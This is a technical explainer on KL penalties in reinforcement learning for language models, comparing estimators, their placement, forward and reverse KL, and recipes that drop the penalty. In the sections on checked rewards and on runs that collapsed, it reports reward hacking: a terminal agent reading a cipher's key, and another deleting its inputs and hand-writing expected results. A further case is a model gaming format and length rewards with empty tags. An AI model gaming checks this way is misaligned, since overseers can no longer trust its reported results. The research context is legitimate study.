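| π(y)/π_ref(y) | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | −1 |
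| 0.1 | 1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −4.61 | −99 |

Near a ratio of 1, the k2 and k3 columns nearly agree. When a response is much more probable under the policy than under the reference model, k3 gives only a weak correction, because its coefficient can never exceed 1. When a response has become much rarer, the k3 correction is very large, but the policy seldom samples that response. When the right answer has probability 0.999, the average k3 gradient is 0.899, and almost all of it comes from the one response in a thousand that is wrong. A batch without a wrong answer gives a k3 gradient of 0.0009, less than half the 0.0023 from k2. So k3 can look like a weak penalty for many batches and then produce one very large update.

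When stability matters most, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty used for the MiniMax-01 model. Its coefficient is π(y) − π_ref(y), which always lies between −1 and 1.

Because the column for k1 is constant, adding β·k1 to the loss is the same as subtracting β from every advantage. This shift averages out over many samples, but it can distort the update from a single batch. With β = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the shift is as large as the reward for a correct answer. An advantage of 0.3 becomes −0.7, so the update makes a good response less likely until other samples compensate.

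### A different optimum

Either penalty alone leads back to the reference model, but with a reward the optima differ. To find the policy that maximises E[r] − β·KL(π_ref || π), add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1 (unrelated to the λ above) and set the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

In the example, λ must satisfy 0.1β/(λ − 1) + 0.9β/λ = 1. At β = 0.5 the solution is λ = 1.0854, so the right answer has probability 0.05/0.0854, or 0.585.

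| β | Right answer at the reverse-KL optimum | Right answer at the forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.585 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.911 |
| 0.04 | almost exactly 1 | 0.964 |

No single adjustment to β makes the forward and reverse penalties equivalent. The forward penalty allows more change than the reverse penalty at β = 0.5, but less at β = 0.1. For small β, the wrong answer keeps a probability of about 0.9β under the forward penalty, while under the reverse penalty it falls exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.04, these probabilities are 3.6% and about one in eight billion.

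Reverse and forward KL also treat rare responses differently. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer with a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum raises that probability to only 2.2%, while the forward-KL optimum raises it to 90%. Forward KL penalizes the policy for making the reference model's usual responses less likely, but depends very little on where the freed probability goes. Training can reach the forward-KL optimum only if the policy samples the rare answer often enough to learn from it.

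These figures use the plain reward. With GRPO's normalisation and very large groups, the right answer's probability p at the balance point satisfies β(p − 0.1) = √(p(1 − p)). At β = 0.04, the wrong answer then has a probability of about 0.13% instead of 3.6%.

Tang and Munos checked the theory on a choice among 100 options with random rewards. With the reverse-KL gradient, the policy approached the tilted reference and got closer as they increased the number of samples per update. With k3 in the loss, the policy stopped improving at some distance from the tilted reference and moved to the forward-KL optimum instead.

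In their language-model tests, the difference mattered when the two models were far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and plotted reward against KL. The curves for k3 and for the reverse-KL gradient were similar, while training with k1 in the loss reached the same reward at a higher KL. They attribute the similarity to the model's small distance from the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. In their distillation experiment, where the two models started far apart, a per-token k2 gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress.

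Tang and Munos consider k3 in the loss a bug. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of KL as a design choice and derive correct losses for both directions. Forward KL is a reasonable objective for a developer who wants to keep the reference model's common behaviours. The stronger complaint about k3 in the loss is that GRPO's published formula gives the penalty as reverse KL, so a user who reasons from the tilted reference will predict the wrong outcome.

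### From a single choice to a sequence

GRPO applies k3 to each token and sums the results. The full KL gradient weights each token's log-probability gradient by the log-ratios at later positions as well, but differentiating GRPO's sum leaves those later log-ratios out. This is because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as constants, even though the loss at each position depends on the tokens before it.

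This explains an apparent conflict between two results. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same average gradient. Tang and Munos prove that a token-level loss gives only part of the KL gradient, even with k2. Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, so their loss adds up the log-ratios before squaring:

½ · (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T)²

The gradient multiplies every token's ∇log π by the total log-ratio, as REINFORCE does with one charge per response. A token-level loss squares first and then adds:

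½ · (δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_T²)

The difference between them consists of the products δ_s·δ_t for different tokens, and these products carry the effect of one token on another. Here are the coefficients for the four-token response used earlier:

| Token | k2 at each token | k3 at each token | k2 on the whole response | Full gradient without earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
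| 2 | −0.5 | −0.65 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The last two columns agree on average over many responses, but the first column of coefficients differs from them however many responses the trainer samples. Both proofs are correct. Whether a k2 loss matches k1 in the reward depends on whether the code sums the log-ratios before or after squaring.

When k3 is applied at each token, the gradient at each position is that of the forward KL between next-token distributions, but the average over positions uses text sampled from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses would use text sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the averaged gradient isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The formula β·π_ref/(λ − r) is therefore exact only for responses that are a single choice, and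 for longer ones it indicates the tendency at each token. Applying k3 to the whole response would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because its coefficient can become very large. If the log-ratios of a response add up to −10, the coefficient is 1 − exp(10), or about −22,000.

### Samples from an older policy

So far we have assumed that the samples come from the current policy. After several gradient steps on one batch they no longer do, so averages over the batch need an importance weight, w = π/π_sampler, the same ratio that PPO clips. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO applies this weight to the advantage but not to the KL term.

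Suppose the right answer had probability 0.5 under the sampler, and a few updates have raised it to 0.6. Without the weight, the k3 loss has an average gradient of 0.542, which matches neither the gradient of the forward KL at that point (0.500) nor that of the reverse KL (0.625).

The correction that Zhang and colleagues propose is to multiply k3 by w inside the loss. Since w contains the policy, automatic differentiation passes through it too:

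∇(w · k) = w · (∇k + k · ∇log π)

The bracket contains both parts of the KL gradient. The weight w therefore corrects for the old samples and restores the part that automatic differentiation left out, so the average becomes the reverse-KL gradient for that token, with either k1 or k3. This holds even on the first step after sampling, when w equals 1 but still has a gradient. DeepSeek later adopted a weighted k3 of this kind for DeepSeek-V3.2. Weighting k2 in the same way doesn't work, because it produces the gradient of the average of k2, which isn't the KL.

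Liu and colleagues correct the problem differently, by holding the coefficient from the loss fixed and multiplying it by the PPO ratio, with clipping. For k2 the coefficient is δ, and the result is the reverse KL. For k3 it is 1 − π_ref/π, and the result, clipping aside, is still the forward KL. Two trainers can therefore both be described as correcting k3 for off-policy samples while one optimises the reverse KL and the other the forward KL.

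Old samples also make the average gradient of k1 in the loss nonzero. This gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, and descending it lowers the probability of the sampled outputs, which pushes the policy further from the sampler. In the example, the gradient is −0.1, and a descent step raises the probability of the right answer above 0.6.

A weight on each token corrects only part of the mismatch, because the preceding text also came from the sampler. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the policy than under the sampler, the product is about 21,000, and a few responses would dominate the batch. Shah and colleagues note that practical systems use token-level ratios for this reason, so every placement they tested is biased once samples are old. Yao and colleagues stress that importance weighting is a separate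 issue from a token's effect on later tokens. A per-token loss misses that effect even when the samples are fresh.

Zhang and colleagues report that their framework reached a best score of 52.1% on AIME 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 40.6% for GRPO. They also changed other things, including the clipping, the selection of prompts and the reference, which they updated periodically to a recent policy, so the gain can't be credited to the KL correction. Neither direction of KL was better on both benchmarks. At the final checkpoint of their fully differentiable versions, forward KL scored 59.4% on AIME 2024 and reverse KL 45.4%, but on AIME 2025 reverse KL led by 52.6% to 47.0%.

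### Averaging over length

GRPO also averages both the advantage term and the penalty over the tokens in each response, so each token in a 5,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 500-token response.

Averaging the penalty over a response's tokens, instead of summing it, removes the pressure towards short answers, but the loss no longer reflects the larger total KL of a longer response. A value of β chosen for one form therefore does not carry over to the other.

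Averaging over each response's tokens also causes k1 in the loss to make responses longer on average. Subtracting β from every advantage no longer cancels out, because the tokens of a short response are pushed down more than those of a long one. Dr. GRPO drops the division by length, and Shah and colleagues divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch in their main experiments.

### Testing the placements

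Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, at most 1,024 tokens per response, and fresh samples for each update.

| Placement | Average gradient for a single choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, with the best scores |
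| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable, with lower scores |

The collapse with k3 in the reward follows from the two-part gradient. The two parts add up to the gradient of the reverse KL. The part from the loss is the gradient of the forward KL, so the part from the reward is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. Minimising that difference means increasing the forward KL. In the two-response example, the penalty in the reward pulls the policy back toward the reference model while the probability of the right answer is below about 0.73, and pushes it further away above that point. When the right answer has probability 0.999, the rare wrong answer has a k3 of 892. Subtracting this penalty from the reward makes the wrong answer even rarer, although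 the reference model gives it probability 0.9.

Putting k1 in the loss adds noise that averages zero, and the damage it does can vary widely between runs. Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β. Qwen was steadier but became unstable at β = 1. Liu and colleagues got better results with this placement. At β = 0.5, their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained almost exactly as it did without a penalty, as expected from noise that averages zero. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same as without a penalty but drifted suddenly further from the reference model late in training.

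For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher in relative terms than k3 in the loss on two sets of mathematics problems, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients help both in and out of the training domain. The results for both models support this, but the gain was larger on science for Qwen and on mathematics for Llama.

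A further test better isolates the effect of the gradient by adding the estimator to both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the gradient, so even k3 gives a correct one. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places scored best on the science questions, k1 in the reward scored best on mathematics, and every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss. This suggests that k3 in the loss does worse because of the missing part of its gradient rather than k3 itself.

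The comparison holds β fixed, but the same β imposes a different constraint in each position. Lower values of β usually gave better scores, so some of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos compared runs at equal KL and found little difference between the two directions, though with a β fifty times smaller. Shah and colleagues found that forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, as expected, and entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, but they say that neither difference explains the gap in scores.

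Liu and colleagues' benchmark averages show how much the penalty's strength can matter. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 problems, with one update per batch and β = 0.5 for every penalty in the loss.

| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
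| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

k2 kept the models closer to the reference model than k3 did and made training steadier, but its scores were slightly lower. Both penalties cost far more than the difference between them. The general tests include multiple-choice questions on which the untrained models scored below the level of guessing, so they probably failed to give answers in the expected form. A strong penalty preserved that failure along with everything else.

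### Asynchronous training

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the samples lag several updates behind. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. They used Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward, but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They found the same pattern of stability with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

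A biased penalty can thus stabilise training on old samples, as long as it pulls towards the reference model. The case for any penalty is weaker when samples are fresh. When Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, with up to 4,096 tokens per response, the run with no penalty did best.

The experiments don't show what happens in larger models or in reasoning runs with tens of thousands of tokens, where the policy can move much further and per-token losses leave out more. The ranking also depends on how the trainer computes advantages, since training with k1 in the reward collapsed under GRPO's normalisation in the runs by Yao and colleagues. When they replaced k1 with k3 in FRPO, their 1.7-billion-parameter model did not collapse. It scored 84.8% on MATH500, compared with 85.3% for k1, and each estimator scored clearly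 higher than the other on one of the AIME tests. Evidently, k3 as a fixed penalty doesn't always cause collapse, at least with the small β of 0.01 used in these runs.

### Settings in training libraries

Two runs with the same reported β may be optimising different objectives, because libraries set the estimator and its placement separately. According to Shah and colleagues, putting k1 in the reward in verl and SkyRL requires the user to turn on the in-reward penalty and select the log-ratio as the estimator. In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the KL-loss option off. Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss entirely. Liu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF has merged their k2 loss. In 2025, Tang and Munos traced the practice of differentiating a KL estimate to open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct, from which later work borrowed.

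## Reasoning recipes that drop the penalty

With β set to zero, the placement and the estimator no longer matter, and the trainer doesn't need a reference model. Several recipes for training models to reason work this way. An early example is *DAPO* (2025), which ByteDance and Tsinghua University used to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from almost zero to 50%. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had taken the same base model to 47%, with twice as many updates.

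### Why recipes set β to zero

RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. DAPO's main argument for dropping the penalty is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from that point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for leaving the penalty out of their main experiments in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*

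The argument for dropping the penalty is stronger when the penalty is in the reward, where it grows with response length. At 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.01, as in the earlier example, DAPO's longest responses (20,480 tokens) would receive a penalty of about 2.05, more than the gap between its rewards for a right answer (1) and a wrong one (−1). The problem mostly disappears when the trainer puts the penalty in the loss and averages it over tokens, as GRPO does. A large distance from the reference model also doesn't prove that all of the change was useful, since a model can pick up habits that don't improve its accuracy.

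DAPO does not test the argument. Its ablation starts from a plain GRPO run that scored 30% and adds five changes one at a time, such as widening the clipping range and removing prompts that the policy always or never gets right. No step compares training with and without the KL term, so the 20-point gain is not evidence for dropping it.

A second argument is that a checked answer is harder to exploit than a reward model. DAPO rewards only the final answer, and rewrites its problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can compare without parsing errors. This works well in mathematics, but checks on more open-ended tasks can be much weaker. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also set β to zero when training terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. A language-model review of their 14,601 generated tasks flagged 76.4% as having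 tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and a further 10.9% as leaking the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

Even after the repairs, a light check of the trained model's test attempts found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model imported a cipher's internal key instead of breaking the cipher. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues didn't train a version with a penalty, so these cases don't show that a penalty would have helped, only that a reward computed by a program is no more reliable than the program itself.

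The penalty was not clearly necessary even with learned rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against one reward model and scored them with a second, "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. At a given KL from the starting point, the gold score was the same whatever the value of β. The penalty acted much like early stopping, making the run settle sooner. It also widened the gap between the two reward models' scores, so the remaining experiments used β = 0. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

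The third argument is that the reference model takes up memory and compute. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics reasoning, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 processors. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a frozen 32-billion-parameter model alone take up 64 gigabytes. The reference model also has to process every training response. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that skipping a comparable pass, in which the trainer recomputes the sampler's probabilities, saved about 15% of the compute in each step.

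The extra memory the penalty requires depends on the training method, however. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so the trainer can recover the reference model by switching those matrices off and needs no second copy. The memory saved by dropping the penalty is also not evidence of whether the penalty was useful.

### A penalty that reversed earlier training

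He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and used it as the reference throughout. They trained the first stage with k3 in the loss and β = 0.001, then continued from the resulting checkpoint in two runs, one with the same penalty and one with β = 0. Both runs had a limit of 16,000 tokens, 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt.

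With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the reference model, and the KL divergence between them fell quickly towards zero. Once the two models were close, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little. The team set β to zero in every training stage of the models they released.

Even a coefficient this small can undo earlier training where the reward doesn't consistently favor one token over another. If a token is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the k3 coefficient is 0.5, which β reduces to 0.0005, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. But many token choices don't affect whether the answer is right. Their advantages are positive about as often as negative and average out over many samples, while the penalty pushes in the same direction every time.

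Prompts that the policy always or never gets right strengthen the effect. Their responses all have an advantage of zero, so those responses add nothing to the reward's part of the gradient but still add to the penalty's part. If half the prompts in a batch are like this, the penalty acts on twice as many responses as the reward does. He et al. remove such prompts partly for this reason.

The length limit may also have contributed. Skywork's first stage normally has a shorter limit, and the policy is rewarded for finishing within it. When the limit rises, that pressure weakens, and the reward no longer discourages the policy from returning to the reference model's longer responses. He and colleagues don't test this explanation.

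Their experiment is good evidence that an old reference model can hold back a later stage of training. It is weaker evidence for dropping the penalty from the start, because both runs started from a first-stage checkpoint trained with the penalty. Using that checkpoint as the reference would also have removed the pull toward the older model. The comparison also covers only one model, one value of β and one benchmark of 30 problems.

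### Runs that collapsed

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained Qwen2-VL, a family of models that accept images and video, on more than 100,000 questions about scanned rooms, such as how many chairs a room contains or how far apart two objects are. They used GRPO with LoRA and 14 responses per question. Training easily collapsed with β = 0 but was stable with β = 0.0001, a tenth of the Skywork value.

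Liao and colleagues' published evidence of collapse without the penalty is a pair of curves for the format reward, which is 1 if a response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags and 0 otherwise. Their best 2-billion-parameter model isn't in that comparison because it was trained without a format reward, on a prompt that asked for a short answer with no tags. Training with β = 0.0001 raised that model's average score on a spatial reasoning benchmark from 23.3% to 35.4%, but it is unknown whether the model would have collapsed without the penalty. Liao and colleagues suggest that the collapse may be related to the nature of visual-spatial problems.

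Another possible explanation is how GRPO computes advantages. If a policy drifts until all 14 responses to a question fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. The KL penalty still has a gradient, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model that can follow the format. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients according to their recent size, so even a coefficient of 0.0001 can produce a noticeable update once the reward's gradient has disappeared.

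The penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. When Liao and colleagues asked the model to write down its observations before answering, it sometimes left them out and still earned the format reward. They added a reward for length, and some responses then repeated the empty tags.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues found a case in which a small penalty didn't prevent collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown puzzle and varied how many updates GRPO made on each batch. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with one it improved at first and then collapsed, while the policy moved far from the reference model. Clipping explains the difference, because it has no effect on the first update after sampling and so never limits a run that makes only one update per batch.

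They then added a penalty to the reference model with a coefficient of 0.001, and the reward still fell to zero at around step 900. They tried no other coefficient. In a separate test, an objective with no clipping and no ratio collapsed after 120 to 180 steps, but became stable once they added a sufficiently strong KL loss. The first result therefore shows only that one weak penalty failed. A stronger one might have worked too, but it would have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

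Their explanation concerns responses about which the policy is already confident. If an update changes the probability of one outcome from p to p + d, with d small, the resulting KL is at least about

d² / ( 2 · p · (1 − p) ).

Changing a token's probability p by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.0026 nats at p = 0.98, about 13 times as much. Updates on near-certain tokens therefore disturb the policy most, whereas a KL penalty restrains only the average deviation. To test the idea, Zhang, Kim and colleagues skipped every response whose tokens had an average log-probability above −0.15, or a typical token probability above 0.86. Training then remained stable with one update per batch and no reference model. Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit depended on which responses they skipped.

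Training with one update per batch and no penalty doesn't always fail. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way for 2,700 steps, also without an entropy bonus, and it reached 69.2% on AIME 2024. They found that making more updates on each batch reduced the variety of the model's output faster and generally lowered its scores, the opposite of what happened on Countdown. Their model was larger than the one in the Countdown experiment and had already learned to reason at length. They also sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 and removed prompts whose responses all got the same result. Neither team isolated which of these differences mattered.

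Training can collapse for many reasons besides a missing KL penalty. The terminal agents' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made training more stable by sampling 32 responses per task instead of 8, and by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Making the simulated computers more reliable could also allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. None of these remedies involves a reference model. A collapse at β = 0 therefore doesn't prove that a run needed the penalty, although adding one can sometimes rescue it, as it did in the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues.

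### What still limits each update

Most recipes with β = 0 still limit how far the policy can move from the sampler. DAPO uses PPO's clipping but raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. With the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO's higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to rise and kept the model's output more varied. DAPO makes 16 updates on each batch, so the clip is active for most of them.

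Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 but moves very little probability, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 and gives a ratio of 0.808, which is still within the usual range. Ratios also exaggerate numerical errors. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and for rare tokens a tiny difference can produce a large ratio.

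Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change in probability. Its simplest version compares the sampled token's probability under the policy and under the sampler. If the two differ by more than a threshold, and the update would widen the difference, DPPO drops that token's gradient. *Tmax* trained its agents with DPPO, using a threshold of 0.1, because pilot runs had been more stable with it than with GRPO. The table shows where each method stops encouraging further change.

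| Sampler's probability and direction | PPO clip (0.8 to 1.2) | DAPO clip (0.8 to 1.28) | DPPO (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, rising | 0.000012 | 0.0000128 | 0.10001 |
| 0.1, rising | 0.12 | 0.128 | 0.2 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.89 |

DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change far more, and those of common tokens less. This could both help and hurt in preserving a pretrained model. A single update can't take much probability away from a token the model was almost sure of, but it can make a token the model almost never produced fairly common.

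Qi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an update's true effect on reward can fall short of the estimate from the sampler's responses. The shortfall is at most

2 · ξ · T · (T − 1) · D²,

where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, T is the number of tokens and D is the largest total variation distance between policy and sampler at any position. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) With ξ = 1, T = 1,000 and D = 0.1, the bound is 19,980, although rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. D would have to be below about 0.001 for the bound to rule anything out. A second bound, based on the average distance per token, is tighter but would still require an average below 0.0005. The theory explains why a trainer should limit total variation. It does not guarantee improvement at the thresholds that recipes use, so the case for those thresholds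 is empirical.

DPPO's cutoff is abrupt, and it does nothing to bring back a token that has already moved too far. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace it with a smooth weight. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies a token's gradient by

1 − |π − π_sampler| / threshold

when the update would move the token further from the sampler. With a threshold of 0.1, a token that has moved by 0.05 gets half its normal gradient, and one that has moved by 0.15 gets −0.5 times its gradient, which pushes it back. When the update already points back towards the sampler, the minus sign becomes a plus and the correction is stronger than usual.

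They compared five objectives in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and three levels of numerical precision. DRPO matched or beat all the others in every setting. An objective with no limit on distance from the sampler did well in some settings but lost accuracy during training in three. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 25% to 17% on the two AIME tests. Clipping was sometimes worse than no limit, and at low precision the ratio-based methods often collapsed early.

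DRPO is a penalty in the loss, but it measures distance from the sampler rather than from the reference model. Yao, Zhou and colleagues tried replacing it with standard KL and total variation penalties, which did worse. They conclude that the gradient a penalty produces matters more than the divergence it is named after, as with k1, k2 and k3.

### Why small steps can add up

Like PPO's clip, DPPO and DRPO measure distance from a sampler that moves with the policy. In the running example, the right answer starts at probability 0.1. With a DPPO threshold of 0.1, it can reach 0.2 on the first batch, 0.3 on the second and 0.9 on the eighth. Reaching 0.9 takes about twelve batches under PPO's clip. The resistance to raising the probability is never greater than it was at the start.

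The same holds for whole distributions. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so if each batch moves the policy by at most 0.1, then after N batches it is at most 0.1 · N from where it began. But total variation never exceeds 1, so after ten batches this limit excludes nothing, and Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps. The steps partly cancel if the reward gives no consistent direction, but limits on distance from the sampler don't affect whether they cancel.

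These limits slow the drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* credits PPO's clipping with a much slower rise in KL from the starting model. Clipping also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though the paper could not explain why. Slowing the drift can be enough if training ends soon, but the total drift is then limited by the length of the run, so a longer run lets the model drift further.

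The learning rate also limits how far each update can move the model. DAPO, *Tmax* and the Countdown experiments all used a rate of 0.000001 with the AdamW optimiser. Because AdamW rescales gradients, each update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so 500 updates can change it by up to about 0.0005. Unlike clipping, this limits the total movement from the starting checkpoint, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of updates, so 2,700 updates allow more than five times as much movement as 500. The limit also applies only to the weights, and no fixed rule converts a change in weights into a change in output. Many tiny changes in the same direction can have a large effect on what the model writes.

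Unlike all of these, a penalty to the reference model can balance the reward. As the policy moves away from the reference, the pull back toward it grows, or at least persists, until it offsets the reward. At β = 0 there is no such pull, so no penalty holds the policy in place while its reward can still rise.

### What the comparisons measured

With β = 0, the objective is the expected reward alone. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective does not refer to the base model, which allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Suppose a prompt has two right responses, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and a wrong one with 0.9. With a reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the 9 to 1 ratio between the right responses. Without it, every policy that gives the wrong response zero probability is equally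 good, whether it splits the probability between the right responses 9 to 1 or 1 to 9, or gives it all to one of them. The policy that training finds depends on the starting point, the samples and the optimiser.

Forgetting is therefore possible at β = 0, but the objective doesn't make it inevitable. Policies that retain the reference model's other abilities are also among the optima, and training on the policy's own samples may favour them. How much a model retains has to be measured, and most of the experiments on dropping the penalty didn't measure it. Liao and colleagues compared format rewards, He and colleagues tracked KL and AIME 2024 accuracy, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues recorded the Countdown reward and the KL from the reference model. These are good tests of whether a run learns its task and stays stable, but a model could pass them all and still lose factual knowledge or stop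 refusing harmful requests.

Ivison and colleagues tested more widely than the others, and their 9-billion-parameter agent, trained without a penalty, improved on more than its training tasks. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. It also gained at least 8 points on Terminal-Bench Lite with each of three other harnesses (the software that connects a model to a terminal).

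But these tests all drew on skills close to the ones the model had practised. On AIME, the trained model could use a terminal, and it had learned to do so for geometry problems. The untrained model scored 67.5% without a terminal, but the paper gives no matching score for the trained one, so we can't tell how training affected its unaided mathematics. We also can't tell what the penalty would have protected, because there was no penalised run for comparison. Finding out would require training two models to the same reward, one with the penalty and one without, and testing them on abilities that the training never rewarded.

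## Partial penalties: which reference, which tokens, which prompts

A KL penalty can provide some protection against drift without holding the whole policy to its starting point. It can measure distance from a newer reference model, count some tokens less than others, or apply to prompts outside the training task. These changes relax different parts of the constraint, so they protect different things.

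### Replacing the reference model

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. The Skywork team hit a similar stall and set β to zero. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a recipe from NVIDIA, instead keeps a small penalty and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which returns every log-ratio to zero.

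In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, with a k3 penalty in the loss and β = 0.0001. They thought the usual argument for dropping the penalty applied mainly to base models, which have not yet learned to reason this way. In a short comparison, entropy fell more slowly with the penalty than at β = 0.

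Training took eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the team replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that AdamW uses. Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. After a reset, training with the same settings raised validation scores again.

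The old reference model may not have caused the drop, since clearing the optimiser's state could also have helped. Later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt. *Scaling Up RL* reports overall gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required tags. The tests covered the same five kinds of task as the training, so they don't measure what the model lost elsewhere.

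DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and replaced the reference model on a fixed schedule. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and copied the latest policy into the reference model every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so they replaced the reference model 25 times before the end. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same β and interval.

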